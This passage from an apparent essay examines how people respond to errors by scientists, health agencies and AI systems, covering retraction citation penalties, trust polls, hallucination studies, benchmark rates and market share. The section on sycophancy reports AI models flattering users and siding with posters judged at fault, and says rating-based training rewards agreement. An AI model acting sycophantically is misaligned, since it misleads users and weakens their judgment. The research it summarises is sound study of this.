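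The penalty seems about the right size. In the earlier newspaper example, one error lowered the chance that the next statement would be true by about a ninth. The rates in that example were invented, though, so the match may be a coincidence.

When authors reported the error themselves, their earlier papers lost no detectable citations. The retracted papers lost over 80% of theirs, whether or not the authors had reported the error. Readers may be rewarding honesty, or authors may be more likely to report innocent errors. Lu and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Authors had reported the error in only 22% of the retractions in the database.

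Researchers who find an error in their own paper can expect to lose fewer citations by reporting it only if the chance that somebody else will discover it is above 55%. If they report it, they lose the 2.88 citations a year that the retracted paper would have kept. If they stay silent, they lose about 5.24 a year if somebody else finds the error and none otherwise. This is still a stronger incentive to report errors than news outlets had in the CBC experiment, where the threshold was about 80%.

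### Whom researchers blame

Researchers treat fraud differently from honest mistakes. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found that citations to a scientist's earlier work fell by about 10% after a retraction, relative to citations to similar scientists who had none. The drop was larger for eminent scientists, but only when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct.

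Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, appear to have found the opposite. The Matthew effect is the tendency of famous scientists to get most of the credit for joint work. The researchers studied retracted papers with several authors, none of whom had another retraction, and again compared the authors' earlier papers with closely matched ones. Eminent authors lost few citations or none. Less established authors lost a substantial number, and lost more if they had an eminent co-author but fewer if a co-author had never published before.

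The two results are compatible because the studies cover different situations. Azoulay and colleagues looked mostly at the head of the laboratory, and it was usually obvious who was to blame. Jin and colleagues chose cases where outsiders could not tell which author had gone wrong. When they looked at authors with several retractions, who were clearly at fault, earlier reputation no longer mattered.

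Bayes' rule produces the same pattern, as Jin and colleagues show with a model of their own. A simpler version uses invented figures. Suppose that a careful researcher introduces a serious error into 1% of papers and a careless one into 10%. Colleagues are 80% sure that a junior author is careful. A journal then retracts one of her papers without saying who caused the error. How far her reputation should fall depends on who else wrote the paper:

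| Her co-author | Belief that the co-author is careful | Belief that she is careful, after the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29% |
| A newcomer | 50% | 63% |
| Another junior author | 80% | 55% |
| An eminent scientist | 99% | 43% |

The eminent scientist's reputation falls only from 99% to 97%. A junior author who did nothing wrong takes most of the blame, even though nobody in this example is biased towards famous people.

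A retraction can also hurt innocent scientists in the same field. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2012) found that a retraction reduced citations to related work, and that the drop was larger after fraud or misconduct than after an honest mistake. New papers and funding in the field also declined. Scientists may have stayed away to protect their own reputations, or because they had learned that the field rested on weak results, which would be a sensible reason.

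Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, found that researchers often stop publishing after a retraction, particularly if they have little experience. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* followed 44 American faculty members whom a federal office had found guilty of misconduct, and most of them published less afterwards. Employers and funders may have caused much of that decline, since they can act on an official finding regardless of what other scientists think.

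### Errors that researchers overlook

Specialists respond strongly to retractions but very little to weaker signs of error. According to *Self-correction in science*, a retraction more than halves a paper's citations, while a failed replication (a repeat of the study that does not produce the same result) seems to have little or no effect. Papers that fail to replicate even get more citations than papers that replicate. Some of those citations may be critical, but publishing striking results would still help a researcher's career.

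Many researchers also miss the retractions. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a report about Covid-19 because of misconduct. *Research Misconduct and Medical Journals* reports that only 115 of 652 verified citations of it mentioned the retraction, although 355 appeared more than three months afterward.

*Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* reports that 18 highly cited scientists accounted for a quarter of all retracted randomised trials, and that journals took longer to retract trials by such authors than trials by others.

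*Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* found no statistically detectable drop in citations for researchers accused of scientific misconduct, either to their retracted papers or to their other papers. The estimates were negative, so there may have been a real loss that was too small for the sample to reveal. An accusation is also weaker evidence than a retraction.

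### How the public judges a scientist who was wrong

Members of the public can rarely repeat an experiment, but they can judge how a scientist behaves. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate an imaginary Researcher X who had published an interesting result. Respondents rated X's ability and ethics and the chance that the result was true, then rated them again after hearing what happened next. The table shows some of the changes, in standard deviations:

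| What happened next | Ability | Ethics | Truth of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else replicated the result | +0.27 | +0.28 | +0.57 |
| X could not replicate it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 | Lower |
| X could not replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 | Lower |
| X moved on to other questions | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.24 |

A scientist who published her own failure to replicate her result gained about as much standing for ability as one whose result held up, and more for ethics, even though people now doubted the result. When someone else failed to replicate it, the original scientist lost standing, especially if she criticised the replication. But she gained standing if she accepted that her result might be wrong or investigated why the two results differed.

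These ratings are reasonable if good scientists are more likely than poor ones to publish their own failures. But the CBC lost trust by admitting its error. The difference may be that an honest scientist can get a false result by chance, while the CBC admitted to poor reporting.

Survey respondents also knew exactly what X had done, which newspaper readers almost never do, and they risked nothing by approving of honesty. They gave their harshest ratings to a scientist who simply moved on, though nobody had found an error in that scientist's work. Ebersole and colleagues put the same questions to 313 psychology researchers, who gave similar answers but forgave moving on more readily. The researchers also thought that a scientist with exciting but uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring but certain results, though they admired the second kind more.

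Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, surveyed 281 published scientists and found that they overestimated how much a failed replication damages a scientist's reputation. Admitting the error did less damage than refusing to. Scientists who overestimate the damage may therefore stay quiet about an error when admitting it would have done them little harm.

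### Revised projections and changing advice

In the spring of 2020, epidemiologists' projections of the spread of Covid-19 changed from week to week. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments, conducted that May and June with more than 6,000 Americans, on how the presentation of such projections affected trust.

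Cornell University's release, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), reports that messages stressing the worst outcomes initially raised support for using models in policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. Messages that admitted uncertainty persuaded fewer people. But reversals in the projections were associated with lower trust in science. Overconfident advisers in the laboratory experiments similarly lost standing.

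A revised projection is not necessarily an error. If a model projects 100,000 deaths without a lockdown and the government then imposes one, the much lower death toll can't show whether the projection was right. A public that compares only the two numbers will punish modellers for a warning that helped prevent deaths.

Kreps and Kriner also varied who criticised the models. People who read a sceptical quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, were 13% less supportive of using models to guide reopening, and less supportive of science in general. Criticism from Republicans had little effect, though it increased support for science among Democrats (Dolan, 2020, *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models*).

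Kriner's explanation is that people already expected Republicans to attack the models. A Bayesian would agree that criticism is more informative when it goes against the critic's own side, just as an outlet that favours A is most believable when it reports B. By that reasoning, praise from Republican governors should also have been persuasive, but it changed little. Either way, the people who lost trust had learned who doubted the models, but nothing new about how accurate the models were.

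Health officials in the United States and Canada first advised the public against wearing masks and later recommended them. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (2021), Gretton, Meyers and colleagues showed 300 people in the two countries short summaries of Covid-19 advice, some stressing how the advice had changed and others describing it as consistent.

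People who read about the changes in advice rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 lower for trustworthiness, on seven-point scales. Ratings of health authorities fell by a similar amount, though the drop in trustworthiness could be due to chance. Intentions to get vaccinated did not change detectably, perhaps because over 80% already planned to. Canadians became less willing to download a contact-tracing app, but Americans did not. In a second study with 1,399 people, the damage disappeared if participants first read a message explaining that advice changes as evidence improves.

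The loss is modest, about 7% of the scale. Some loss is reasonable, since advice that changes was wrong at least once. But the summaries did not indicate whether the officials had been careless or had followed the evidence available at the time, and a careful reader should treat the two differently. The explanation may have worked by making readers consider that the officials had followed the evidence, but it could equally protect officials who were careless.

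### Trust in US health agencies

Trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US federal public health agency, has fallen far since 2020. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in January 2026 that 55% of Democrats, 46% of independents and 43% of Republicans trusted it for vaccine information. Six years earlier, according to KFF, 85% of all Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted it for information on the coronavirus. Hamel and Kearney (2026), in *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust*, caution that the question's wording changed over time, and vaccines are a more divisive subject than a new virus was. Still, a change of wording could hardly cut the Republican figure by more than half.

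Most of that Republican decline had happened by 2023. The CDC gave everyone the same advice, so its errors alone cannot explain why one party lost so much more trust. *An Experimental Study on how Messaging from CDC Affects Attitudes* lists attacks on the agency by President Trump and by House Republicans, who in 2023 accused its director of misrepresenting how well the vaccines worked. Republicans could have learned from these attacks about real errors that Democrats heard less about, or simply that their side distrusted the CDC. The polls cannot separate these effects, but the Cuomo experiment suggests that criticism can reduce trust even without evidence of an error.

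Distrust of scientists on the political right also began long before the pandemic, as *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* points out. The pandemic did not reduce trust everywhere. In one survey of 2,035 people, *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased*, 33% said they had come to trust scientists more since it began and 7% said less. In another survey, *Public views of coronavirus science and scientists*, people remembered trusting coronavirus science less in November 2020 than in March. Both surveys relied on memory, which people's later opinions can distort.

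The most recent fall has a different cause. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) found that 50% of adults trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% in spring 2025. Trust in the Harvard series had stayed around 75% from 2022 to 2025, so it was not steadily declining before the fall. The series starts too late to show any damage from the changes of advice in 2020.

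Between the last two polls, the Trump administration's new leadership changed the CDC's staff and its advice, including the recommended childhood vaccine schedule. KFF found that Democrats' trust in the CDC on vaccines fell from 64% to 55% between September 2025 and January 2026, while Republicans' barely changed. Democrats had partisan reasons to distrust the new leaders. They also had reason to give the CDC's good record less weight when judging its new recommendations, because the people and procedures behind that record were no longer in place. Neither reason depends on people having caught the agency in an error, so most of the 27-point fall is probably not punishment for past mistakes.

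Trust in state health departments also fell, from 80% to 66%, and trust in local ones fell from 82% to 70%, according to SSRS's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026), though most of these departments had no new leaders in Washington or at home. Yet the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health found strong support in both parties for requiring childhood vaccines. Many people seem to have stopped trusting the CDC but still support what it used to recommend.

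### Why specialists punish more precisely

A scientist deciding whether to cite a paper can look up whether its journal has retracted it and read the reason. If the result matters to her own work, she may have to repeat the experiment, and she can lose months if the result is false. Unlike someone answering a poll, she has a reason to check and knows enough to tell a contaminated sample from invented data.

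Scientists know whose names are on a paper, so they usually blame the right people. The exception is when a team shares the blame, and junior authors suffer for errors that may not be theirs. The public usually hears that "scientists" or "health officials" changed their minds. When Gretton and colleagues asked people to rate those groups as a whole, participants gave the whole group, including its careful experts, lower ratings for advice that particular officials had given.

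A researcher who doubts one author can drop that author and keep relying on the rest of the field, because for most claims she can cite another paper. A parent who doubts the CDC's vaccine schedule has only one such agency to turn to. She can ask a doctor, but if she distrusts doctors too, she has to either follow the official advice or ignore it.

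## How people treat an AI system after it makes errors

Audiences may judge software differently from the health officials, newspapers and analysts in the earlier sections. Psychologists studied this before chatbots existed, using algorithms, meaning formulas that turn data into forecasts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour in which such formulas beat human forecasters by 10% on average, but many people still prefer human forecasters.

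### Dropping an algorithm sooner than a person

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three, participants acted as admissions officers for a business school and used application files to predict how past students had ranked in their class. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers. In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to first see the results of the human's forecasts, a statistical model's forecasts, both or neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the human's forecasts or the model's. The human forecaster was the participant in all but one experiment, where it was another person.

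The model was more accurate every time. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly change how often people bet on the human. Among the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model outperform the human. Even those who did bet on the model less often than people who had not seen its results, although in one experiment that difference could be due to chance.

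Part of this reaction is reasonable, because people who had not seen the model's results were more confident in it than in the human. In the student task, a forecast earned $1 if it came within five percentiles of the truth, and the model would have earned about $1.78 out of a possible $10. Anyone who had expected near-perfect forecasts learned from these results that the model was much less accurate.

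Suppose a good model errs 1% of the time and a poor one 20%, while a good human forecaster errs 10% of the time and a poor one 20% (invented figures). Somebody who is 80% sure that each is good should, after one error from each, be only 17% sure of the model but 67% sure of the human. This can justify losing more trust in the model, but not choosing the human, because the bonus depended on which forecaster would do better next, and most of the people who saw both had good evidence about that. Those who were equally confident in the two mostly chose the human.

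Later work narrowed the finding. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, though earlier studies had found that people trust their friends more on matters of taste, such as books and jokes. This preference is compatible with the original finding if people initially trust algorithms more than other people but lose that trust when they see errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

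Chatbot users can always change an answer by editing it or asking again. They are also seldom shown the right answer, whereas participants in the 2015 study saw it after every forecast. Both differences should make people more forgiving of chatbots than the participants were of the statistical model.

### What people will pay for a tool that fails

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how much errors reduce people's reliance on a generative AI tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions, and randomly varied whether one, three or five of the attempts failed. To keep people attentive, they paid ten cents for each correct guess about whether an attempt would succeed. They then showed participants a summary with the percentage of failures.

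Participants next bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. They earned $0.50 whenever it produced the right one. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. A person who thinks the tool will succeed 60% of the time, and doesn't mind risk, should bid $0.30.

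A Bayesian who began by thinking every success rate equally likely would put the tool's rate at 10 in 12 after seeing one failure in ten, and at 6 in 12 after seeing five. The table compares her bids with the average bids in the experiment:

| Failures seen, out of 10 | Average bid | Bid of a Bayesian who doesn't mind risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.42 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.33 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

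People bid less for tools that had failed more often, and the differences are larger than chance would easily produce. But their bids fell by 6 cents while the Bayesian's fell by 17, so they dropped about a third as much. People bid nearly as much as the Bayesian for the tool that failed half the time. The gap was larger for the tool that failed once, which they valued at little more than a tool they had seen fail five times.

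Risk aversion, a preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same average payoff, explains some of this. A risk-averse person might bid only 65% of what a chance is worth, which matches the $0.27 that people bid after one failure. But the same person would bid $0.16 after five failures, while the actual average was $0.21.

Users' doubts about their own prompts have the same effect. The demonstrations used prompts supposedly written by somebody else, but participants had to write their own and didn't learn whether those prompts had worked until the end. Somebody who expects 65% of her prompts to be good enough would bid 65% of the full value, whatever the tool's record, so her bids would also fall too steeply.

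Past experience with AI could flatten the bids further. Suppose participants began with the opinion of such tools they would have formed from seeing 12 attempts, nine of them successful, and expected 65% of their own prompts to work. They would bid $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, the same as the real participants. Many other combinations would fit three numbers equally well, so this shows only that the bids could be rational. Inattentive participants bidding near the middle of the range, which ran from nothing to just under $0.50, could also have produced them.

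One result suggests that past experience affects how people react to an AI system's errors. Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference between average bids after failures on easy diagrams and on hard ones ($0.23 and $0.25), although they had expected the easy failures to put people off more because they are more surprising. The exception was people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After seeing five failures on easy diagrams, they bid nine cents less than people who often did. People with less of an opinion to start with should react more to new evidence. But the researchers found this only in a follow-up analysis, so it needs repeating.

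Participants bid only 29% more for a tool that succeeds nine times in ten than for one that succeeds five times in ten, though the better tool is 80% more likely to do the job. If buyers outside the laboratory behave similarly, companies gain only modestly from making a tool more accurate. The participants also saw every failure and then a tally, which chatbot users never get.

### Trust after a hallucination

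A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online about their experience of hallucinations, using many open-ended questions. Most respondents were in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 68% said they had come across a hallucination, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. When asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor fall and 31% a significant fall.

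The half whose trust didn't change may have been right. Four in five participants already knew that chatbots hallucinate, and an error that people expect gives them little new information. One participant had been very sceptical from the beginning. Some of those who reported a large fall in trust first learned about hallucinations from the survey's own example. One of them, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether. The survey therefore partly measures the effect of learning that hallucinations exist. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university and LinkedIn, so their participants probably knew more about the problem than most users do.

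Few participants reported using chatbots less. Two said they had cut back, and another had gone back to searching with Google. One had become suspicious but did not use ChatGPT any less. About one in nine deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One of them wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the information had to be correct. Low stakes don't make an answer more likely to be true, so this participant seems to be describing reliance, which can sensibly depend on the stakes.

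A similar gap appears among the wider public. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries, found that people expected news to become less trustworthy if AI played a larger part in producing it. Despite the majority's doubts, the share who used AI to get news doubled from 3% to 6% over the same period. The new users may not be the people with doubts, since chatbot users trust news from chatbots much more than other people do.

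### When warnings lower trust but not reliance

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review what happens when organisations give customers, patients or employees an AI adviser, such as an airline's service chatbot. They distinguish scepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a hurried patient may act on an answer despite suspecting that it is wrong, and even a careful patient who checks the answer may miss the error.

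All 18 studies in the review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. So when users followed a false answer, researchers usually couldn't tell whether the users had failed to suspect it, failed to check it or checked it badly. Most of the studies also used simulated searches, quizzes and similar tasks rather than real advisory services.

Warnings mostly failed to change behaviour. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, a message discrediting AI as a source made people trust AI less in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular AI-generated false claims. Similarly, people who learned of CNN's false report said they trusted the network less but did not rely on it less.

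Specific descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail worked better than general information, and helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A user who knows that a chatbot often invents citations can check the citations instead of checking everything.

### How many errors users notice

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an AI assistant's answers to see how often people caught them. They gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing an apartment in Chicago or a smart lock. Each decision came with a short brief that set three firm requirements, such as having the lock installed within a week. Each participant received three answers, two of which each broke one requirement. People could find each error just by comparing the answer with the brief.

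Participants named the planted error in 38% of the faulty answers in one condition and 30% in another. Yet 143 of the 180 (79%) had said they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI. These figures are not strictly comparable, because people may check more carefully when choosing their own apartment. The researchers promised a small bonus for careful answers but never mentioned errors, just as people normally use a chatbot without being prompted to look for them.

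Factual errors were harder to catch than broken requirements. Zheng and colleagues tested both in a pilot with 21 people. The factual errors contradicted the answer's own sources, which people could open to check. Six people caught the broken requirement and only one caught the factual error, so Zheng and colleagues dropped factual errors from the main experiment. With only 21 people, the true rate of noticing factual errors could be higher, but probably no more than about 24%.

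These rates are low enough for trust to grow while errors accumulate. In the earlier newspaper example, the less careful reader's trust rises as long as she hears of errors in fewer than about one in seven reports (14%). Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 30% of its answers, like the poor newspaper in that example. A user who noticed 38% of the errors would notice an error in about 11% of answers, and a user who noticed one in 21 errors would notice an error in about 1.4% of answers. Both would gradually become convinced that the chatbot was good.

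People's reports of how often they check AI output vary widely. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% said they always verify chatbot answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said never. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked. Differences in the questions explain some of the gap. But some of Ryser and colleagues' participants who said they checked everything also admitted accepting summaries uncritically, so the 38% is probably too high.

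How an assistant presents itself can make users check its answers less. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, half of the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install a lock themselves. This group felt better understood and was more satisfied with the answers, but spent less time reviewing them and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were most likely to miss errors in the parts of the answer that the questions had covered. General trust in the assistant was the same in both groups, so a survey of trust would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

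An assistant's questions normally improve its answer by revealing what the user wants. Zheng and colleagues kept the number of errors the same in both groups, which isolates the questions' effect on checking but leaves out this benefit. In practice, a user who answers such questions might check less and still make a better decision.

Sometimes users can't tell an error in the answer from a mistake of their own. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. Some people used an AI model to help work out what was wrong, while a control group used whatever they normally would. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Much seems to have gone wrong in the conversations, perhaps because people left out symptoms or misread the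 replies. A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis this way has no good way to tell whether the model was at fault, and may never learn that the diagnosis was wrong.

### Apologies and misplaced blame

A chatbot usually apologises when a user points out an error. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people pairs of apologies for three kinds of mistake and asked which they preferred. People generally liked apologies that explained what had gone wrong. For career advice based on a gender stereotype, they preferred one that acknowledged the user's feelings. For an invented citation, which they considered serious, they had no clear preference. The study did not test whether a good apology keeps users from leaving. It also left out mistakes that a user could not plausibly detect, for which chatbots don't apologise.

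Users who catch an AI system's error may blame someone else, as when people in the BBC's survey blamed the news outlet that the system had cited. Courts also often hold the person or organisation that used the AI system responsible. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. Judges in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing citations that an AI system had invented.

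Blaming someone other than the AI company for an AI system's error can be fair, since a lawyer, for example, has a duty to check citations. It can also put indirect pressure on AI companies, because an airline that pays for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to buy a better one. But a newspaper that loses readers' trust over a faulty AI summary of its reporting can do little about it, because it neither made the system nor chose to use it.

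### Preferring answers that agree

Users can judge whether they like an answer even when they can't judge whether it is accurate. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The test cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

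Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed either to support them or to disagree. The table shows how much higher or lower people's average ratings were with the agreeable AI than with the critical one:

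| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

In the imagined disputes, people rated the agreeable reply higher even though it contradicted the forum's verdict. Many did not recognise the flattery, so they were not simply choosing comfort over accuracy. Participants called the agreeable AI objective, fair or honest as often as they did the critical one. As in the example of the perfect source and the coin-flipper, people who are already fairly sure they were in the right will think an AI that agrees with them is better informed, even if they want only the truth.

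The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. The critical version of GPT-4o was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than an accurate adviser would usually be. A balanced reply might have scored closer to the agreeable one. The ratings also cover only what people said they would do, and nobody measured whether they came back. The disputes were personal, so few had a provably correct answer. A user who misses a train because the AI gave the wrong time has a much clearer reason to be annoyed.

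In a later version of the study in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict.

People also like confident and complete answers. Blanchard and colleagues report that when an AI's answer came with an explanation, people rated the answer more highly, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. Citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because sources make checking easier. But Ryser and colleagues cite research in which references raised trust even when they were invented or irrelevant, and trust fell only once people checked them. In another experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people shopping for a car were more satisfied with an AI search tool than with ordinary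 search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

These preferences affect the models, because companies use people's ratings of answers to train them. If raters score an agreeable answer 9% higher than a critical one, and can't tell which is correct, training will favour agreement. Cheng and colleagues also point out that developers have little reason to reduce flattery while it keeps people coming back. They suggest that users may like flattery less once they notice it, as people do when a friend's praise turns out to be insincere. Users did object when an update made GPT-4o obviously flattering.

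## Whether sales and AI companies respond to inaccuracy

Individual users notice only some of an AI system's errors and often keep using it after noticing one. An AI company could still lose business over errors, because independent testers publish error rates that any buyer can read, and a law firm or government department can lose money when an AI system invents a source.

### How often assistants get things wrong

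The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published the broadest test of AI assistants on the news a year ago. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Gemini did worst, with such problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant.

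Many of these problems were sourcing faults rather than falsehoods. Serious sourcing faults, such as a missing or wrong attribution, affected 31% of answers and largely explain Gemini's result. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Because a true answer can have a bad citation, the 20% figure is the closest to a rate of false answers. The graders may have been strict because broadcasters compete with assistants for an audience. The BBC's own results improved somewhat between its first test, published in February 2025, and the second, and the companies have since replaced their models.

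Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has more recent figures from a test of factual recall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its hallucination rate as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

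A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The table shows what happens to the whole set of questions, with the last column and the 65% worked out from the published scores:

| Model | Answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |

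Out of 100 questions, Opus 5.5 gives seven more right answers than Carbon and 12 more wrong ones. Opus 5.5 is better for someone who loses little from a wrong answer, such as a person looking for ideas to check later. Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The questions are hard and test what a model remembers, but many chatbots can search the web, so everyday error rates may be quite different.

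Users would find it hard to discover these differences themselves. A user would need to ask about 30 questions this hard, and check every answer, to tell a model that is wrong 17% of the time from one that is wrong 5% of the time with odds of ten to one. If she noticed only one error in 21, as participants did in the small pilot study of factual errors, she would need several hundred questions.

### Accuracy and market share

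The assistants' market shares do not follow these scores. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives estimates by the web analytics firm Similarweb of visits to generative AI websites in October 2026. ChatGPT had 55.7% of visits, Gemini had 24.2%, up from 13.6% a year earlier, and Claude had 11.5%, up from 2.3%.

Gemini's share of visits therefore rose by more than ten percentage points in the year after the EBU ranked it last, and most of that gain came before Google had fixed its models' tendency to guess. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had a hallucination rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate was 38 points lower for its successor. The rate fell to 4% with Argon in September 2026. Gemini's share of visits peaked at about 27.8% around May and had slipped by October. Claude's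 share grew fivefold in the year, although its leading model guessed about as often as OpenAI's.

ChatGPT has also kept growing. It had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November, 200 million more than two months before, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview with the head of ChatGPT's consumer product. But it had lost market share by June, when Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini.

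None of this proves that users ignore accuracy. When Artificial Analysis published its results, Google was offering Carbon and Argon only to selected users, so most people could not switch to them. Similarweb leaves out phone apps, where Google has an advantage because it makes Android. The tested models were set to think as hard as they can, but many people use a free version that runs a smaller model. With only three large companies to compare, one popular feature or a new default setting could hide an effect of accuracy.

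AI companies seem to think that buyers look at error rates. When OpenAI launched its model Astra in September 2026, the announcement included a hallucination rate. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that this figure changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. OpenAI had chosen the test itself, and Artificial Analysis later measured a rate of 50% for GPT-6 Astra on a different one.

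### What business customers respond to

Businesses that build AI into their products usually pay by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. They can switch models more easily than a bond issuer can change rating agencies. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied these businesses' purchases in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models.

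Leading models on OpenRouter usually kept first place for only a few months. The ten most used in December 2025 had about 60% of all usage, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. Customers who switch this often could punish a bad model quickly, but by the time they learn where a model tends to go wrong, they may soon be using its successor.

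Demirer and colleagues also estimated how much sales respond to price. Several firms often sell access to the same open model, whose weights anybody can download and run, so the researchers could compare the firms' prices for the same model day by day. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens sold (an elasticity of −1.11). Some of that response came from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send a request to a cheaper seller.

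We can learn little from this estimate about how customers weigh price against accuracy, because every seller in the comparison offered the same model. The study also did not include hallucination as a variable. Demirer and colleagues measured quality with an older version of Artificial Analysis' index, which combined eight tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. A model that scored one point higher cost about 4% more, but none of the tests penalized confident wrong answers.

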